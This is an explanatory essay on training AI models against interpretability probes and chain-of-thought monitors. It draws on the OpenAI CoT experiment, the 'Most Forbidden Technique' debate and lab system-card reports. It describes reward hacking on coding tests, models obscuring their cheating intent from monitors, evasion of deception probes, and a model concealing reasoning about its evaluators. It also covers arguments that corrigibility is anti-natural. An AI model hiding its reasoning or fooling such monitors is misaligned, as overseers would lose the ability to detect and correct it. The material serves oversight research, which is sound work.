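Goodfire, whose plans to use internals in training have drawn public criticism, summarises the lesson of such methods as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients). Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. Developers who want only the arithmetic might find the direction for pirate speech and delete it from each gradient. This fails because the model still has to predict pirate speech, so it learns another way to produce it. Inoculation prompting instead asks for pirate speech in the prompt, which removes much of the pressure to learn it as a permanent habit.

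The reasoning can be put as a comparison. Let R_u be the reward from the best solution that has the unwanted trait, R_p the reward from the best solution without it, and E the cost of getting around the intervention. Evasion pays only if R_u − E is greater than R_p, so an intervention should hold when

E > R_u − R_p

If the unwanted solution earns a reward of 10 and the permitted one earns 9.5, an intervention is strong enough if evading it lowers the model's reward by more than 0.5. If the permitted solution earns only 2, evasion has to lower the reward by more than 8. A fairly weak tool may therefore be enough to steer a model between two ways of doing a task equally well, while a much stronger one may fail to stop it from doing what the task requires.

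This helps explain why CAFT can work even though it blocks the gradient along fixed directions, like the method that fails on pirate speech. A model could in principle rebuild the missing concept elsewhere, but it can write insecure code without being generally malevolent, so it gains little by rebuilding malevolence. Similarly, in Goodfire's hallucination experiment, learning to correct errors seems to have been easier than learning to write text that would fool a probe on a frozen model.

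The comparison is only a guide, because gradient descent doesn't compare finished solutions. It takes whatever small step lowers the loss, and it may keep finding such steps long after the model has learned an acceptable solution. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found this in *BLOCK-EM*, which tests a method closer to an ordinary penalty. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening one of these features in the original model made it misbehave, and reversing the change in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. During fine-tuning, they compared the model with a frozen copy and penalised any change in these features towards misalignment:

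L = L_task + λ × (the sum of the squares of those changes)

They then trained the model to give bad financial advice, which without the penalty made 40% of its answers to general questions misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but made 12% of the answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Across six kinds of bad training data, penalising the same 20 features reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. The method also gave a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting in their tests. These results all came from a penalty whose gradients run through the internal reading. This is the most direct route, and the one McGrath warns against for probes.

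But these results came after a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. When they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, the misalignment disappeared again, so it was passing through that layer in directions that the 20 features did not cover. They searched again and found more such features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The model had a harmless way to do its task from the start, which can delay evasion of the penalty for a long time but does not rule it out.

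### When planning pays

For myopia, R_u − R_p is the extra reward a model earns by choosing outputs for their later consequences. This difference is close to zero in imitative amplification, because a myopic model can match the human's answers as well as any other model can. An overseer checking for myopia there would be steering training between myopic and non-myopic models that earn nearly the same reward.

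The difference is much larger for agents that developers reward for the outcome of a long task. Such an agent may get more reward by spending its first hour on preparation that helps only at the end. A myopic agent loses more reward when the result depends more on such choices. Penalising internal signs of long-term planning would then be like deleting pirate speech from the gradient, because the task would still reward planning in a form that the tool does not detect. MONA would help by shrinking the difference, at least for plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

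The difference also depends on how precisely the tool can detect what developers want to penalise. Developers mostly want a model to plan for the user's project, but not for its own influence. On many tasks, a model that does only the first should earn nearly as much reward as one that does both. Training would therefore be easier with a tool that can distinguish the two than with one that detects only whether the model is considering the distant future, since penalising all such thinking would also discourage long-term planning for the user's project.

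McGrath makes a similar point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. A model needs it both to flatter its users and to understand what they are asking for, so removing it altogether would ruin the model. Applying CAFT to the directions for long-range prediction would have the same drawback, because even a myopic model needs them to imitate a far-sighted person.

Preventative steering has a different problem here. Developers could add a vector for seeking long-term influence during training, so that the model has less need to learn the trait. But in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own actions, and Riché and colleagues note that inoculation prompts can push its exploration towards unwanted strategies. Steering could well do the same. A model steered towards seeking influence might try ways of gaining it, and the reward would strengthen any that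 worked.

Corrigibility is more often the easy case. In most training tasks nobody tries to correct the model or shut it down, so a willingness to accept correction doesn't reduce its reward. That willingness does reduce reward when the model scores less for being interrupted, as the delivery robot did. Developers have some control over this, because they decide how to score a task that they interrupt.

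A small difference in reward between corrigible and incorrigible models reduces only the pressure that the task itself puts on a model to evade the tool. If both get the same reward, the task doesn't push a model towards corrigibility either, so the outcome depends on how accurately the tool distinguishes them.

It would also be hard to find out whether the tool had worked. Goodfire could check its probes against the web, because the truth of a claim about a court case doesn't depend on the model. Developers have no comparable source for checking whether a model is myopic, or whether it would accept correction when the stakes were high. Balsam said that, given current understanding, he would not recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. Goodfire was applying them to concrete, low-stakes problems where it could measure the results carefully.

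## The rule against training on the monitor

Many AI safety researchers go further than Balsam and don't want training to use any reading of how a model thinks. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment behind this view. It studied a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers, rather than the model's activations.

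### Penalising written reasoning

Baker and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. A second language model, the monitor, read the first model's chain of thought and judged whether it showed an intent to cheat. At first the monitor's verdict had no effect on the reward. The model often stated its intention openly, so reading its reasoning exposed far more cheating than looking only at its actions.

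The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. This prevented some of the cheating, but most of it continued, and the monitor no longer caught it because the reasoning had stopped showing the intention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, makes the general point that using a chain-of-thought monitor as a reward model compromises monitorability.

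The model cheated in both runs because cheating earned reward. Without the penalty, the developers could see from the model's reasoning that training had gone wrong and fix the tests, but with it, the monitor would have shown steady improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought for now, even if that means tolerating reasoning they dislike.

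### From a warning to a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted something like this in 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The argument does not show how much of each a developer would get.

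Yudkowsky also thought nobody had a general method for putting a particular inner property into a system, or for verifying that it was there. He called corrigibility "anti-natural" for a system that reasons about consequences, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody shuts the system down. If he is right, the extra reward for being incorrigible grows with a model's ability to plan, and the comparison in the last section becomes less favourable. An intervention that works on today's models might fail on one that understands that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal.

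The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule in "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025), a post that discusses Baker's result. In the central passage, which Long quotes in *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz says developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method the model used to produce it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. Developers rely on that technique to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

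Read literally, the rule forbids most of the methods in the last two sections. It rules out putting a probe in the loss or the reward, and probably SOLiD, which uses readings of the model's internals to decide some of its labels. It allows MONA, which trains only on what the model does. But Mowshowitz's reason for the rule doesn't cover everything the rule forbids. A method that used internal readings but left developers as able to detect misbehaviour as before would break the rule without causing the harm it is meant to prevent. Most of the later argument is about whether such methods exist.

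### Whether the result carries over to activations

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a transformer can do only so many steps of serial reasoning internally, so it has to write out part of any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. This gives written reasoning an unusual advantage as something to monitor. The text may still be hard to understand, because a model could in principle use words with meanings that people can't decode.

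Activations carry all of a model's computation, long or short, so a model can't do without them either. But a person can read a whole chain of thought, whereas a probe picks up only a small part of what the activations contain. A commenter on Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argued that developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning that produced it, and then the internals that produced the reasoning. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that training has obfuscated the internals, and in that case they have no earlier stage left to check.

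*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 essay, reaches the opposite conclusion, that probes are easier to justify in training than monitors of written reasoning. If a penalty moves some computation out of the text and into the activations, no monitor of the text will find it. Researchers can replace a probe by fitting a new one on different data, at a different layer, or after training. People also never read activations directly, so a penalty on a probe does not spoil something that human auditors were using.

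The essay bases much of its case on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues' study of how models evade deception probes. When a probe only lowers the reward, no gradient runs through it, as was true of Baker's monitor, so the penalty puts no direct pressure on the activations. The penalty can still favour text that the probe misjudges. In some of the study's runs, models justified their cheating in terms that lowered the probe's score, so Baker's main finding carries over to probes in this respect.

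The evasion was avoidable in their setting. The model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would score it, and a length penalty made hardcoding the expected answer the best strategy. Training was much more likely to produce honest models when the detector penalty and KL penalty were strong enough. These models passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat, and the result held for all four models the researchers studied.

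They also found that a model's activations can shift away from a probe even when no one has trained against it. After ordinary reinforcement learning in the same environment, the AUROC of deception probes fitted on other material fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The models had apparently come to represent hardcoding as honest, and the share of their responses endorsing it rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A new probe fitted on examples from this environment still detected hardcoding perfectly. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the shift. This weakens the case for abstaining from training on a monitor, because keeping a general deception probe out of training did not keep it accurate.

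Other settings look less safe. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to flag. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so some of it came from changes in the activations. The July essay attributes the difference to the coding task having an honest solution available, whereas no honest response earned a high reward in Gupta and Jenner's setting.

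The essay also cites *Steering RL Training*, in which a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy ended reward hacking in every run. The probe did better than a perfect monitor deliberately degraded to 90% accuracy, perhaps because it detected early signs of cheating. A minority of runs still showed signs of evasion. The evidence so far suggests that Baker's result is a good guide to weak penalties on behaviour that earns reward, but not to cases where an honest solution is easy to find. This evidence comes mostly from coding tasks with a recognisable cheat, which is very different from a hidden long-term goal.

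### Goodfire's plan and its critics

The argument became much more public in February 2026, after Goodfire set out a plan it calls intentional design. Interpretability tools would break each training update into labelled parts, and developers would choose which parts the model learns. Later, a language model with a written constitution might watch what the model being trained learns from every example and decide what it should generalise. Goodfire wants this to replace the usual cycle of training a model, evaluating it, adjusting the training and starting again.

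One critic valued that cycle because it is crude. If developers change only the data and the rewards, there is some assurance that nobody has optimised the model's internals to look good. Another argued that choosing among the parts of an update would be safe only if the tools found every part and labelled it correctly. Otherwise, training pressure would shift to the parts nobody understands. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment gives this some support, since misalignment gradually returned through directions that their chosen features did not cover.

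The most common objection was that interpretability should be a held-out test. Machine learning researchers keep some data out of training so they can measure whether a model has learned the task or just the examples. Critics want to treat transparency tools the same way and use them only to audit the finished model. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector and then uses the same detector to certify the model, a good result shows little more than that training optimised the model to pass the detector.

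A commenter on Nanda's essay worried that laboratories invert the burden of proof by assuming that a useful method causes no obfuscation until someone proves otherwise. The commenter's main example was that Anthropic had originally optimised the chain of thought, and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that doing so causes obfuscation. The commenter expected laboratories to adopt a method that seemed to solve reward hacking by training against internals, even if no trustworthy held-out detector remained.

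### Nanda's defence

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers train freely on behaviour, avoid training on the chain of thought, and rarely train on internals. Nanda saw no fundamental reason to draw the line there. Where it should go depends on facts nobody has established, and using internals might make some things easier to specify, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

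A commenter replied that the line follows from the need for a held-out detector. Nanda agreed that one was needed but thought "model internals" was too broad a category to count as one detector. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones might still work. If both fail, developers might still be able to use activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training against a probe for one concept may also leave probes for other concepts intact.

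How much a held-out tool helps depends on whether it tends to miss the same models as the tool used in training. Suppose 100 misaligned models have all learned to pass the training tool, and the held-out tool normally catches 80% of misaligned models. If the two tools' failures are unrelated, the held-out tool catches 80 of the 100. If 75 of the models pass the training tool in a way that also gets them past the held-out tool, it catches 80% of the other 25, or 20 models. The held-out tool's ordinary accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a developer can't use that figure to tell which case applies.

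Goodfire proposed using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing, divided by how much compute they need. Training needs methods that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they run constantly. A test before deployment happens once, so developers could use activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. Goodfire acknowledged that if all interpretability tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, a model that breaks the assumption could defeat all of them. Wehner and Fritz had already tried a smaller version of this separation on toxicity, training a model against one set of probes and then checking whether independently trained probes could still detect toxicity.

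Nanda considered some uses of internals riskier than others. He worried less about fixed probes than about regularly refitted ones, and thought adding a probe's score to the reward was less dangerous than sending gradients through the probe. He also guessed that training for pure capability would do less damage to auditing than training for safety. For example, using a probe to discourage clumsy error handling in code is unlikely to affect how a model represents deception. Preventing reward hacking is an awkward case because it makes a model both more useful and safer, and the training might damage deception detectors in general.

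One commenter objected to Nanda's view of refitting. A model might respond to a probe penalty by behaving better, by shifting its activations in a way that a refitted probe can still read, or by shifting them so that no such probe can read them. Nanda accepted the risk of an unreadable shift when a developer first adds a probe, but was reluctant to refit the probe after a readable shift. The commenter argued that one readable shift makes another likely, and is little evidence about the chance of an unreadable one. Nanda still thought that repeated refitting would eventually make the model impossible to probe. The harmfulness experiments support the commenter so far, since refitting left the activations readable, but their runs were short.

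Nanda also doubted that the held-out test was very useful yet. He trusted no existing lie detector, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its audits as experimental and not the basis for any conclusion. Even a reliable test might not be enough because, as Yudkowsky argues in his list, knowing that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a more capable one that isn't. A company whose model fails its own audit, and which has no way to fix the problem, must either stop or, like its competitors, carry on anyway.

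But a test may be worth protecting before it works. If the tools improve, a developer who has already trained on most of them will have fewer left to audit with. Nanda's answer was to do the research now, while the stakes are low. An experiment can settle, for instance, whether training against a fixed probe breaks activation oracles. He added that to condemn a method, researchers would have to show obfuscation and also show either that the method had failed to change the behaviour or that the tool it broke was useful.

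Nanda's reassurance about timing was less convincing. He expected frontier laboratories not to adopt the method hastily, because changing their training software is awkward. A commenter pointed out that adding a probe score to the reward requires only running the probe on the model's activations and including the result, and another thought the changes would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". He also considered it one of the less dangerous versions, so the concession matters most if someone combines this version with frequent refitting of the probe, which a commenter thought would not be hard.

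### What to keep in reserve

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's own founders agreed that its techniques were immature and probably not yet suitable for frontier models. The dispute was therefore partly about what the research would lead to. It resumed in July, when Goodfire offered a private test version of Silico, a training platform that reproduces its use of probes as rewards, and people on social media accused the company of building the forbidden technique.

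The July essay proposes a less sweeping rule, which it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo. Developers may train on a proxy if they keep another measure for validation and train on nothing remotely similar to that measure. Similarity is hard to judge. Two measures may share blind spots from the start, or they may start with different ones and degrade together when training optimises either. An accuracy test before training can reveal some shared blind spots, but only a training run can show whether the measures degrade together. A commenter concluded that training on one method may be a good trade, and that the trouble begins when developers use up every reliable method they have.

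For corrigibility, the choice of tool may matter more than the choice of rule. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* considers a system that has learned to avoid shutdown because staying active helps it achieve its goals. It argues that a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features probably would not remove this behaviour robustly, but that a method that captured the deep structure of the model's thinking, and diverted it early in training, might. The essay asks anyone training on a probe to explain why they expect the method to keep working. This is fairer than a ban, but no existing tool captures that deep structure.

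*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that whether to train on interpretability tools depends on the model's architecture. In the system it describes, learned beliefs sit in a separate part that the reward function can't manipulate directly. An overseer could then read those beliefs with less risk that the reward would reshape them to produce a favourable reading. This resembles Hubinger's early sketch of a model divided into a world model, a search and an objective. Ordinary language models have no such division, so the argument gives little support to training them on what interpretability tools find.

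### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI both consider it a mistake to grade a model's chain of thought, and both have done it. The reward code had access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were also affected. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident at the company.

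OpenAI found its own cases by building a system to detect such grading and running it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of the responses. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the model's scores on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found the same monitorability.

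In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the incident had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected responses and loses reward for it. The affected responses are 1.5% of the total, so this would happen in 15 of every million responses (the review prints a figure ten times higher). In a run of ten trillion tokens, which Redwood considers possible, those responses would contain about 150 million tokens. That is perhaps enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and its monitorability score might not change. Redwood estimates a chance of around 3% that the training suppressed such signs.

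Monitors might still catch that model if it acted on the goal, because it would probably have to reason about the action. But the developers would have lost an early sign that the goal existed. The review also warns against focusing only on this error. Models trained on older models' outputs can inherit unreadable reasoning from them, and rewards for good answers can change the reasoning even when no grader sees it. Keeping a monitor out of the reward therefore isn't enough to keep it working, as with the drifting deception probes.

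Internal readings can reveal reasoning that a monitor of the model's text would miss. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic, in its audits, found evidence that Mythos Preview sometimes reasoned internally about how an evaluator would score its work, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. At least one case involved deliberate concealment.

By November 2026, Anthropic had a related problem with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Their outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research among the evidence Anthropic relies on, alongside monitoring during training, reviews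 of internal transcripts and external testing.

OpenAI depends more on written reasoning. It includes monitorability results in its system cards and has released test data and code on its alignment blog so that other developers can measure monitorability too. In the model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still described monitoring the chain of thought as the company's main bet, but wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", as *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* reports.

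OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the same model better aligned than its predecessor and credits this partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. These two findings are hard to interpret separately. The system card from OpenAI (2026) counts "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it is being graded or monitored, only when it appears in the chain of thought. If a model can do more of this reasoning without writing it down, the measure may fall while the behaviour stays the same. Internal readings then become more valuable as a check, and a developer loses more by training on them.

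In November 2026 OpenAI made Goodfire one of its first four embedded assessors, which are outside organisations that work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training runs for debugging and alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. In February, one critic suspected Goodfire of planning to sell frontier companies help with using model internals in training. Nanda thought this would be a poor business because there were about five possible customers, all able to do the work themselves. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the new role looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

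Other researchers complained that the assessors had too little access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In Goodfire's case, how OpenAI uses the results matters as much as access. OpenAI's researchers are to use the results to make safety improvements, and the published description doesn't mention putting readings into a reward. But if they repeatedly read a model's internals, change the training and read again with the same tools, they will gradually select for models that look good on those tools. OpenAI would then need a different tool, kept out of that cycle, to check whether the improvements were real.
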